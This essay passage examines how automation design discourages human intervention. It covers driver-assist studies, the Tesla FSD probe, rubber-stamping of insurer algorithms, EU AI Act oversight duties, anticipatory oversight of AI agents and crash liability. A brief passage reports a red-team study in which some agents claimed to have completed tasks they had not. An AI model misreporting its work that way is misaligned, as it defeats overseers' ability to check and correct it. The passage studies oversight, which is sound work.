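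The owners watched three videos filmed from a car of their own make with the automation on. In one, the road was empty. In another, the car overtook a pickup truck whose trailer was very close to the lane line. In the third, the truck swerved in and out of its lane before the car overtook it. After each video, they said whether they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

Owners whose lane centring stayed on were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane on the empty road, 26% more likely beside the truck, and 29% more likely after the truck had swerved. They were also 40% less likely to have both hands off the wheel beside the truck and 48% less likely after it had swerved, but there was no clear difference on the empty road. The steering figures account for what each owner would have done without automation, and the hands-off figures account for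 how often the owner usually drove hands-free.

The table gives the unadjusted answers for the video with the swerving truck.

| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lane centring when the driver steers** | Switches off | Switches off | Stays on | Stays on |
| **Would steer to one side, automation on** | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| **Would steer to one side, automation off** | 48% | 45% | 43% | 54% |
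| **Would have no hands on the wheel, automation on** | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| **Would brake and stay behind, automation on** | 7% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| **Would stay behind, automation off** | 12% | 11% | 11% | 19% |

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) gives the lead author's explanation that drivers become less willing to steer because switching the system back on is a nuisance. Drivers in the van case are discouraged in the same way, but from braking rather than steering. In the formula, this discouragement lowers *e*.

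However, most owners of all four makes believed that their lane centring stayed on when they steered, and it is hard to see how Tesla owners could be avoiding a nuisance they don't know about. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the influence is largely implicit. That is plausible, because people can learn to avoid something unpleasant without being able to say what it is, and the driver who hit the van might not have been able to explain their hesitation either. But the survey can't show that this happened. Mueller and colleagues also acknowledge that people who would rather not steer may be more likely to buy a Tesla or a GM car.

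The Nissan figures are another reason for caution. Nissan's lane centring stays on when the driver steers, yet the share of its owners who would steer to one side fell from 54% with the automation off to 41% with it on, about as large a drop as for Tesla and GM. The comparison is rough, because only the question about driving without automation included the option of staying behind. Still, it suggests that having the automation on can make people less inclined to steer, even when steering doesn't switch off the lane centring.

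The last two rows concern the brake. In every group, fewer owners would stay behind the truck with the automation on than with it off, and the same was true when the truck had not swerved. Braking switches off all four systems, so the difference could arise because the nuisance discourages owners from braking, or because they trust the car to overtake. Telling these explanations apart would require a car whose automation resumes by itself after the driver brakes, and none of these four does.

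All of these findings come from people who watched a video and then said what they would do. A driver beside a real swerving truck might behave quite differently.

### Failures without a warning

Some failures trigger an alert, so the driver knows to take over. In a silent failure, the automation makes an error without any warning. The driver has to notice the error by watching the road, often after months of relying largely on the car's alerts. Drivers who are used to frequent warnings may also come to assume that all is well when there are none.

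The American road-safety regulator NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 how Tesla's FSD responds when glare, fog or dust reduces visibility. The software is supposed to detect when its cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an "engineering analysis" and listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Transport Topics reported that a review of the crashes had raised concern that the system does not detect degraded visibility and warn drivers appropriately. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes it as the step that typically comes before a recall.

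The investigation shows why a disclaimer is a poor substitute for a warning. Tesla tells drivers that bad weather can interfere with the cameras, but a driver looking through a clear windscreen may not know that low sun has just blinded one of them. One Tesla user interviewed had noticed this happening and said it made the car feel unsafe. A driver who had not noticed would have had no reason to be more careful.

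### Names and marketing

A system's name can shape what drivers expect before they use it. Drivers who believe that a car drives itself will see less need to watch it, and may assume that it is being cautious when it hesitates and that its mistakes are deliberate. The belief can therefore lower both *d* and *e*. Car experts and regulators have called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because drivers must always watch the road, according to an Associated Press report that Newsday carried in March 2026.

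Safety statistics can have the same effect as a system's name. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter asking NHTSA about Tesla's claims that FSD is far safer than human driving. Citing a Reuters investigation, the letter called the analysis behind those claims weak and misleading, and warned that the claims "may shape how drivers use" the system.

Many owners misunderstand their cars. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought that their systems let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although both systems required hands on the wheel. Other owners underestimated their systems. GM and Ford advertise hands-free driving heavily, yet 59% of GM's customers and 46% of Ford's believed that their cars did not allow it for long periods. If advertising had a simple, strong effect on owners' beliefs, these last two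 percentages would be much lower.

The Tesla interviews also suggest that experience with a system can affect drivers' alertness more than its name does. Drivers were more alert with "Full Self-Driving" than with "Autopilot" because they had seen it make more mistakes. Tesla had also warned them, before giving them access, that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". A misleading name probably does the most harm to new owners and to people who have not yet seen the car fail. None of these studies measured whether a different name would make the same drivers intervene more often.

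### Skills that fade from disuse

Bainbridge's point about skill applies to cars. A driver who rarely steers gets less practice at it, but still has to take over in situations the automation can't handle, which are likely to be harder than average. Even a driver who notices the problem and wants to act may do so clumsily or too late.

Losing skill could also make drivers less willing to intervene. In Mueller and colleagues' survey, owners who thought they drove better than their system were more likely to want to be involved in the steering, while those who thought the system was better were more likely to leave things to it. Between 24% and 45% of owners, depending on the make and the video, thought they would steer better than the car. If drivers lose confidence as they lose skill, they may defer to the automation even when it is wrong.

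The evidence that drivers lose manual skill by using automation is mostly anecdotal. One Tesla user said that turning the automation off was "like starting out driving again all over". Another doubted they could get through Atlanta's highways without Autopilot, though they may have found those highways frightening before they owned the car. The on-road studies did not test manual skill, and they followed each driver for about a month, which is probably too short for an experienced driver to forget much.

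### Attention reminders and how drivers learn them

Manufacturers know that drivers stop paying attention, and most cars with partial automation monitor whether they do. Some have a camera that follows the driver's eyes or head, and others have sensors in the steering wheel. If the driver seems disengaged, the car gives increasingly insistent alerts. Some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the automation for a time.

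*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examines how people respond to this over time. Fourteen drivers who had never used partial automation each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot in these cars used small turning forces on the wheel to infer that the driver's hands were on it. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. Further warnings added sounds, and the last stage slowed the car and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

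Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, 98% of which ended at the silent first stage. From the first week to the fourth, first-stage alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before an alert escalated. When they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert, they also did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

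The alerts did change the behaviour that the car measured. Drivers usually stopped an alert by nudging the wheel, in 3% of cases with a knee or another part of the body. In about half of the first-stage alerts for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the alert began. These drivers had to push the wheel, which they could do without looking up. IIHS reported its president, David Harkey, as saying that people who are trained to think that nudging the wheel counts as paying attention will nudge the wheel.

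Lockouts seem to have worked better, since only one of the 16 happened in the last week. But the evidence comes from very few people, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. Losing Autopilot is a penalty, like the chime and the half-minute delay in the van case, but it follows inattention rather than braking. Drivers can therefore learn from a lockout to pay attention, whereas the chime can discourage them from braking.

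Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation might leave drivers less time to disengage, but they have not tested this. These changes might also annoy the many drivers who already have a hand on the wheel when an alert comes.

### Drivers who cannot respond and drivers who do not

Drivers who respond badly to a failure may be willing to intervene but unable to do so in time, like the truck drivers in Calvert and colleagues' platoon. Suryana and colleagues cite a finding that 78% of drivers were unable to override phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Driving hands-free also makes drivers less able to respond well. Mueller and colleagues review research showing that people steer sooner when their hands are already on the wheel, and drift further from the centre of the lane while intervening if they had been driving hands-free.

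Other evidence concerns drivers who could have responded. The owners in the survey had unlimited time to say what they would do, so a lack of time cannot explain why their answers differed between makes. In the month-long Autopilot study, drivers whose hands were off the wheel when an alert began put a hand back in about 2.8 seconds in both the first week and the fourth, even though they spent more time disengaged by the fourth. Responding to a hazard without an alert is harder, and that study did not measure it.

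Distraction belongs to both kinds, depending on which moment we consider. A driver reading a phone when a van appears may be unable to brake in time, but they could have left the phone alone. That is harder to say of a driver whose attention faded while they watched the road for an hour. The studies with Volvo and Tesla cars mostly recorded visible distractions, such as using a phone or eating, so they show more about what drivers chose to do than about how far attention fades when drivers try to concentrate.

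The best evidence that some drivers see a hazard and wait comes from test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018. Participants supervised a car with highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but had not made them understand that they needed to act. A camera and a steering sensor would have recorded these drivers, and the driver who hit the van, as attentive.

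## How decision-support tools and AI agents discourage people from overriding them

A doctor checking a suggested prescription, or a claims reviewer reading a recommended refusal, usually has more time than a driver and doesn't have to push against a steering wheel. Disagreeing with the software may take only a few clicks, but it may then require a long form or an awkward conversation with a manager, and the reviewer may face the same choice hundreds of times a week.

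In the earlier formula, such costs lower *e*, which here is the chance that a reviewer who has noticed an error overrides the software.

### The cost of disagreeing

If the software pre-fills its recommended answer, a reviewer can accept it with one click. A reviewer who disagrees has to clear the answer, choose another and perhaps type a reason. Asking for reasons can be sensible, because it makes reviewers think and leaves a record that developers can learn from, but it discourages overriding when only reviewers who disagree have to give them.

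Extra steps matter more when time is short. Suppose a reviewer has to clear 40 cases in a four-hour shift. Reading a case takes five minutes, and overriding the recommendation takes another ten because of the form. Reading uses 200 of the 240 minutes, which leaves time for four overrides. If the software is wrong about six cases, the reviewer is allowed to correct them all but can't do so without missing the target or skimming some files.

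ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so at that speed even a doctor willing to overrule the software has almost no opportunity to do so.

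Managers can also penalise disagreement directly. In 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide, but a case manager who thought a patient needed another week would still have had to consider the risk to their job.

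People can face a penalty for overriding a tool even when no manager imposes one. Cédric Villani's 2018 report on AI for the French government observed that a judge finds it far easier to follow an algorithm that presents a prisoner as dangerous than to study the record and order a release. A judge who goes against the algorithm will have to explain why if the prisoner reoffends, but if the judge follows it and keeps a harmless person in prison, probably nobody will ever find out.

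Software can also make people doubt their own judgement before they disagree with it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model helps staff decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks found that staff were tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match the model's. People can also fail to challenge a tool because they assume that somebody has rigorously validated it. For this reason, according to the AI Now Institute, officials in Washington, D.C., used one tool for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court.

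### Warnings and requests that people stop reading

*Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 24 doctors at Ghent University Hospital about hypothetical decision-support tools. Many feared "alert fatigue", in which people receive so many pop-ups that they become numb to them. The paper also cites an earlier finding that users ignore between 49% and 96% of the medication alerts that interrupt their work.

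These figures show people dismissing a computer's warnings, which is almost the opposite of deferring to its advice, but the same habit can lead to both. When nearly every interruption is unimportant, people give whatever answer gets them back to work soonest. They close a drug warning, but they approve the request when an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) asks permission to act.

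The doctors in Ghent disagreed about the remedy. One thought it dangerous that a doctor could close a pop-up without changing anything. Another did not want the computer to block doctors, who had their own reasons for what they did. A third gave one such reason, that a patient may do better with the treatment their doctor knows best than with the one the software recommends. Forcing doctors to change their orders would make the alerts harder to ignore, but it would also block some good decisions based on facts the software does not have.

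Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Users can also let the agent proceed without asking. The company reported in February 2026 that new users did this in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so experience doesn't necessarily make people careless. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble instead, which may be a better use of their attention. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they were no more watchful.

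### What a high acceptance rate leaves open

People may accept nearly all of a tool's recommendations because nearly all of them are right. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. One reviewer overrides 45 of the wrong recommendations and 5 of the right ones. Another overrides 5 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%, so the rate alone cannot distinguish an excellent reviewer from one who does more harm than good.

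A reviewer who accepts every error may not have noticed any. To show that a design discourages people, an investigator needs evidence that they noticed errors and would have overridden more of them if overriding had been easier. The investigator can plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the software's, then remove the override form for a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. If both halves notice the planted errors equally often but the half without the form corrects more of them, the form has lowered *e*. The investigator should also count needless overrides, since removing the form may increase those too.

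When there is no experiment, asking people why they accept a tool's decisions can help show whether something discourages them from overriding it. Polish job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Their reasons included a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a sense that the process was objective. Clerks could have accepted as many decisions because the algorithm was very good, but that would not explain their fear of repercussions.

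Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, is even harder to prove in court. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain that a single decision will rarely be enough. Psychologists usually need many decisions and a controlled experiment, which would be slow and expensive to run after the event. They think courts will have to depend on experts who review the working conditions and check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

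It may also be unclear which decisions were wrong. In an example they discuss, ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the software selects three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the software maker's 80% fairness threshold. The person overseeing the software might still judge the selection fair and accept it, and a difference of one candidate is weak evidence either way. An investigator who counted that acceptance as a failure of oversight would be assuming that the selection was unfair, which is disputed.

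### Why people supervise good but imperfect tools worst

Even if a manager abolished every form and penalty, reviewers could still miss errors. The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argue that people supervise a system worst when it is good but imperfect. They call this the control problem and trace the idea to Bainbridge's work. The problem has several causes, but they focus on the supervisor's growing assumption that the machine is right.

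A decision-support tool is most dangerous when it is reliable enough that its users stop being suspicious but still makes errors they need to catch. The invented figures below show how a better tool could lead to more wrong decisions.

| | Software is right by itself | Reviewer corrects its errors | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor tool** | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| **Good but imperfect tool** | 95% | 10% | 45 |
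| **Nearly perfect tool** | 99.9% | 0% | 1 |

The good tool makes only a quarter as many errors as the poor one, but more errors get past its reviewers. This happens only if vigilance falls steeply, which with these tools means that reviewers correct fewer than 20% of the good tool's errors. The control problem is therefore a reason to doubt that reviewers will catch a good tool's errors, but not a general reason to prefer bad tools.

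Most of the evidence for the problem comes from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control. A 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that experts are as prone to complacency as novices, and that practice does not eliminate it. Complacency is worst when the supervisor has to attend to other tasks at the same time. Adding another person may not help, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task.

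Accountability may reduce automation bias. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, participants showed less of this bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Under a target like naviHealth's, staff are instead accountable for agreeing with the software, whether or not it is right.

Zerilli and his co-authors do not think anyone can cure complacency, so they propose working around it. Designers should divide a decision into parts, automate only the parts that software does better than people, and leave the rest entirely to people. That way, nobody has to spend the day monitoring software that is usually right. Where people and software do a part about equally well, they can take turns, which keeps the people in practice.

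Their example is a 2018 plan by New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation to use software to assess claims. The corporation covers people injured in accidents regardless of fault. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. The software checks whether a claim is complete, then whether it describes a recognisable kind of accident. A statistical model built from 12 million earlier claims estimates how likely the claim is to deserve acceptance, and another estimates how complex it is. The software can accept a straightforward claim, such as one for stitches after a cut, but it cannot refuse any, so every claim it does not accept goes to a member of staff.

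This removes the most worrying kind of override, in which a member of staff has to contradict a computer to help an injured person. Nobody has to check the easy acceptances either. Wrong acceptances still cost money, but an insurer can check a sample of them later without leaving anyone untreated in the meantime. Few decisions can be split this way. A judge, for example, can't grant bail automatically in the easy cases, because the mistakes would be more than a minor expense.

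The proposal also relies on a standard that Zerilli and his co-authors describe as both "near perfect" and "better than human", which are very different. They mention software that could detect Alzheimer's disease up to a decade before symptoms with over 80% accuracy, far better than any human pathologist. Such a tool could still be wrong about nearly one person in five, and a doctor who knows the patient might catch some of those mistakes. If doctors stop looking because the software beats them on average, complacency still does harm. Complacency stops mattering only when a person could add almost nothing to the software's judgment, and that is harder for software to achieve than outperforming a person working alone.

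### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

EU law will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in education, credit scoring and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of that part of the AI Act as amended to July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be in a position to:

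- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

When software identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate confirmation is important because people make less effort when they share a task.

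As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas such as education and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that developers are supposed to follow. By October 2026, those bodies had published one standard, on quality management.

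Article 14 applies quite directly to interface design. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes ten minutes, the developer has given the overseer the power to override but has arguably not made oversight effective. Article 14 applies less directly to organisational pressure, because it places its duties on the developer, while the hospital or insurer that uses the software decides how many cases each person reviews and what happens to those who disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier call this division of duties a tense asymmetry. The developer has to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in another organisation's workplace, and workload is one of its causes.

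The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". On a reasonable reading, someone who faces dismissal for overriding the software hardly has the authority to do so, and someone with a few seconds per case lacks support. But the text does not mention quotas or penalties, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources when they put oversight into practice.

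The developer may be able to close some of this gap. Article 14 allows developers to specify measures for their customers to take, and Article 26 requires customers to follow the instructions for use. In those instructions, a developer could state a maximum number of cases per hour and say that managers must not set targets for how often staff agree with the software. But few developers will want to tell their customers that the product requires more staff.

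Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty about automation bias requires developers to do more than display a notice, though developers may prefer that reading, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. But they warn that a developer who fills the screen with doubts about the software may lead overseers to reject good recommendations, which can also violate people's rights.

The EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, may cover organisational pressure more easily. In a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even if a person could formally decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could count as automated under this test even when everyone has complied with the AI Act's oversight rules.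 An insurer whose staff are afraid to disagree with its software might be unable to claim that a human made the decision.

### Setting an agent's limits beforehand

An AI agent may not give its user a single recommendation to accept or reject. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group leader whose agent manages her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every action, she might as well do the work herself. If she only looks at an occasional summary, she may learn of a problem after it has done harm.

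Baum and colleagues propose that she do much of her overseeing before the agent starts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which is meant to make the agent track her distal reasons and not just the proximal reason for each reply. It has four kinds of content. For the research leader, they might look like this:

- **Purposes:** answer routine messages promptly and protect her time for research.
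- **Limits:** share documents with other researchers who need them, but never with journalists.
- **Considerations to weigh when no rule settles the matter:** confidentiality and the group's reputation.
- **Escalation conditions:** ask her when a request is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when the agent is unsure.

The agent then follows this agenda for a week. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the meetings it declines are with students who want supervision. The agent also sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen researchers, each of whom has a plausible reason to see it. If she had been approving these actions one at a time, she might well have approved them all.

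At the end of the week she inspects what the agent did. She learns from the pattern of refusals that she cares more about supervising students than her agenda indicated, and from the spread of the manuscript that she wants stricter confidentiality. She might reserve two hours a week for students and tell the agent to ask before it shares any unpublished work. The cycle repeats the next week with the revised agenda. Baum and colleagues describe it as a spiral because each round should improve the agenda.

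For this to work, the software must let her express reasons with exceptions as well as flat rules, keep records she can read, and put her revisions into effect quickly. These requirements also affect how readily she intervenes. If changing the agenda took a day, she would tolerate a lot of bad behaviour from the agent before doing it. When changing it is easy, she can refuse a whole class of actions once instead of one at a time, and the agent interrupts her less often.

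Baum and colleagues also use the agenda example to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that, if good reasons belong equally to everyone, tracking them can't show who is responsible. The research leader's reasons come from her roles. She ought to make time for these students because she supervises them, and a stranger has no such duty. The answer works for her, but Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it limits their account to cases where somebody has a suitable role.

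One objection is that all this gives the research leader only an illusion of control. An auditor might be impressed by her written agenda, schedule of inspections and history of revisions even if they made no difference to the agent. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They reply that an agenda made of real reasons differs from a compliance checklist, that reading a week's pattern differs from filing a report, and that the research leader must answer for the agent's actions whether or not she completed the paperwork. They concede that these features only make an illusion easier to detect. Making her answerable gives people someone to question, but it isn't evidence that she was in control.

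Inspection is the weakest part of the proposal, which moves the supervisor's work to a quieter time of the week but doesn't remove it. At 30 items an hour, the agent handles 1,200 in a 40-hour week, and spending ten seconds on each would take her more than three hours. She will need summaries, but a summary arranged by topic could hide the refused students. Arranging it by who was asking would reveal them at once, but someone has to think of doing that first. After several months without a bad surprise, she may also stop inspecting at all, which would bring back the control problem.

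She can check whether her control is real by applying the tracking test to one of her instructions. A colleague can add a few fake violations to the records and see whether she finds them. A year of inspections that never led to a revision would also be a bad sign.

The records themselves may be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study that Baum and colleagues cite, researchers tried to make working agents misbehave and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not. An inspector who relied on an agent's own reports would miss this, so the records should come from a system the agent cannot edit, such as the mail server. Baum and colleagues think that current agents do not meet their requirements, and that where the risks are high, organisations should postpone using agents until they do.

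Once the agent has sent the manuscript, the research leader cannot recall it by inspecting the agent's work. She needs the agent to ask before it does anything she cannot undo, so some requests for approval have to stay. If the escalation conditions are too sensitive, she will get so many requests that she stops reading them, and if they are too lax, the agent will send the next manuscript without asking.

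## Who is responsible when a discouraged person fails to intervene

After a crash like the one with the van, most people would look first at the driver, who had a working brake pedal and did not press it in time. A fair judge would also consider how months of using the car had affected the driver. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary people make allowance for such effects in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*.

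They recruited 250 people with driving licences through an online platform and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five short stories about a driver called Robyn. In all five, the car had driven itself well for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. The stories differed in what Robyn had been doing just before:

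- paying full attention to the car and the road
- looking for a podcast on the car's screen for a few seconds
- wondering briefly what to have for dinner
- reading news articles on the screen for a few minutes
- daydreaming about holiday plans

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how aware Robyn was of the situation, how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the crash.

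They recognised that distraction made Robyn less aware and so less able to prevent the crash, yet they held a distracted Robyn more responsible than an attentive one. It made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to read the news or had drifted into a daydream. Robyn's reduced ability did not shift responsibility to the manufacturer or the car. In the statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility was about 56 points lower than Robyn's, and the car's was about 65 points lower.

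The participants' comments help to explain this. Most were about the responsibility Robyn had taken on. Participants said that Robyn had chosen to use the car, should have known from the manual what it required, and had not supervised it properly. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react held Robyn less responsible.

Beckers and colleagues think that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car. This is too simple as a general rule, because it also matters how the driver lost that ability. A drunk driver has very little of it and is still fully to blame. A driver chooses to read the news, but mind-wandering is a predictable effect of monitoring for a long time. The most troubling result is therefore that participants treated the two kinds of distraction alike.

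The study has several limits. The question about responsibility covered legal and causal responsibility as well as moral blame, so a high score need not mean that Robyn deserved blame. Of the 250 people recruited, 201 never or rarely drove with partial automation. The published text describes both the shorter and the longer daydream as lasting "a few seconds", so the study is weak evidence about whether the length of a distraction matters. Robyn's car signalled that it needed help, whereas the driver of the car that hit the van got no warning and had learned from the car not to brake.

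Earlier studies that Beckers and colleagues cite found that people shift blame to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver cannot override a fully autonomous car. A working pedal therefore seems to keep the blame on the driver. If so, a manufacturer has a reason to leave the pedal in place even if the car's design discourages nearly everyone from pressing it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and this person absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term fits Robyn better than it fits the driver who hit the van, because that driver had time to brake. But the driver could deserve some blame and still receive much more than their share.

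### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. A paid operator sat at the wheel. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, because she had been looking at her phone. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

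The investigators also criticised the design and the company. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. When it detected an emergency, it delayed its response by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it relied on the operator for emergency braking. Uber had removed the second operator who used to ride in each car. It could have checked recordings of the remaining operators but rarely did, and it had no adequate way of dealing with their complacency.

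Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, use this crash to show how the tracking condition widens the range of people who may be responsible. The car would have responded if the operator had braked, so on a narrow view she was the one in control. But the car's behaviour also depended on more distal plans. Uber wanted to develop its technology by testing features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that both seem to bear some of the blame, and that both owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

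The car clearly failed the tracking condition. It responded to Uber's reason to avoid needless braking but not to a much stronger reason to brake, the person in its path. It is less clear that Uber is to blame just because the car served its plan. The people who built the road also made the test possible, and nobody would blame them. The case against Uber is stronger because of what its managers could have known, such as how operators behaved after hours of watching a car drive itself, which is a question for the tracing condition.

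Oddly, Uber's arrangement may have met the formal terms of the tracing condition, even though it was so poor. The operator knew that the car was experimental, that her job was to watch the road, and that she would have to answer for failing to. Uber's managers were also in a position to understand the risk and their own part in it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own version of the condition is stricter. It requires that a person be able to comply with their role and that the system fit people's "technical, motivational, moral capacities". They warn that drivers become scapegoats when nobody has sufficiently studied and trained these capacities. Uber's arrangement failed this standard. The wording also comes close to the intermediate reading of tracing, on which a design must leave an ordinarily conscientious person motivated to do their part. A manufacturer that discourages its drivers from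 braking therefore cannot object that the condition leaves out motivation.

### How courts have divided the fault

Prosecutors charged the Tempe operator with negligent homicide in 2020, having already decided not to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A criminal court can only find each defendant guilty or not guilty, so if prosecutors charge only the operator, the court cannot assign the company a share of the fault.

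A civil jury can divide responsibility, as one in Miami did in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

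Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was entirely at fault, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot, leading McGee to take his eyes off the road, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025). The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla alone to pay a further $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, nearly three-quarters of the $329 million total.

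Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla so heavily when the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But a company's share of the fault for one crash doesn't settle how heavily it should be punished. McGee's lapse endangered people near one car on one evening, while a manufacturer's design and marketing choices affect every car it sells. A company could deserve a small share of the blame for each of a thousand crashes and still have behaved worse than any of the drivers.

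In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards deter useful innovation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December.

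Even if the verdict stands, Tesla may pay less than the jury ordered. IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million* reports that a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla bases the limit on its $43 million share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs base it on the whole $129 million, which would leave the $200 million punitive award unchanged.

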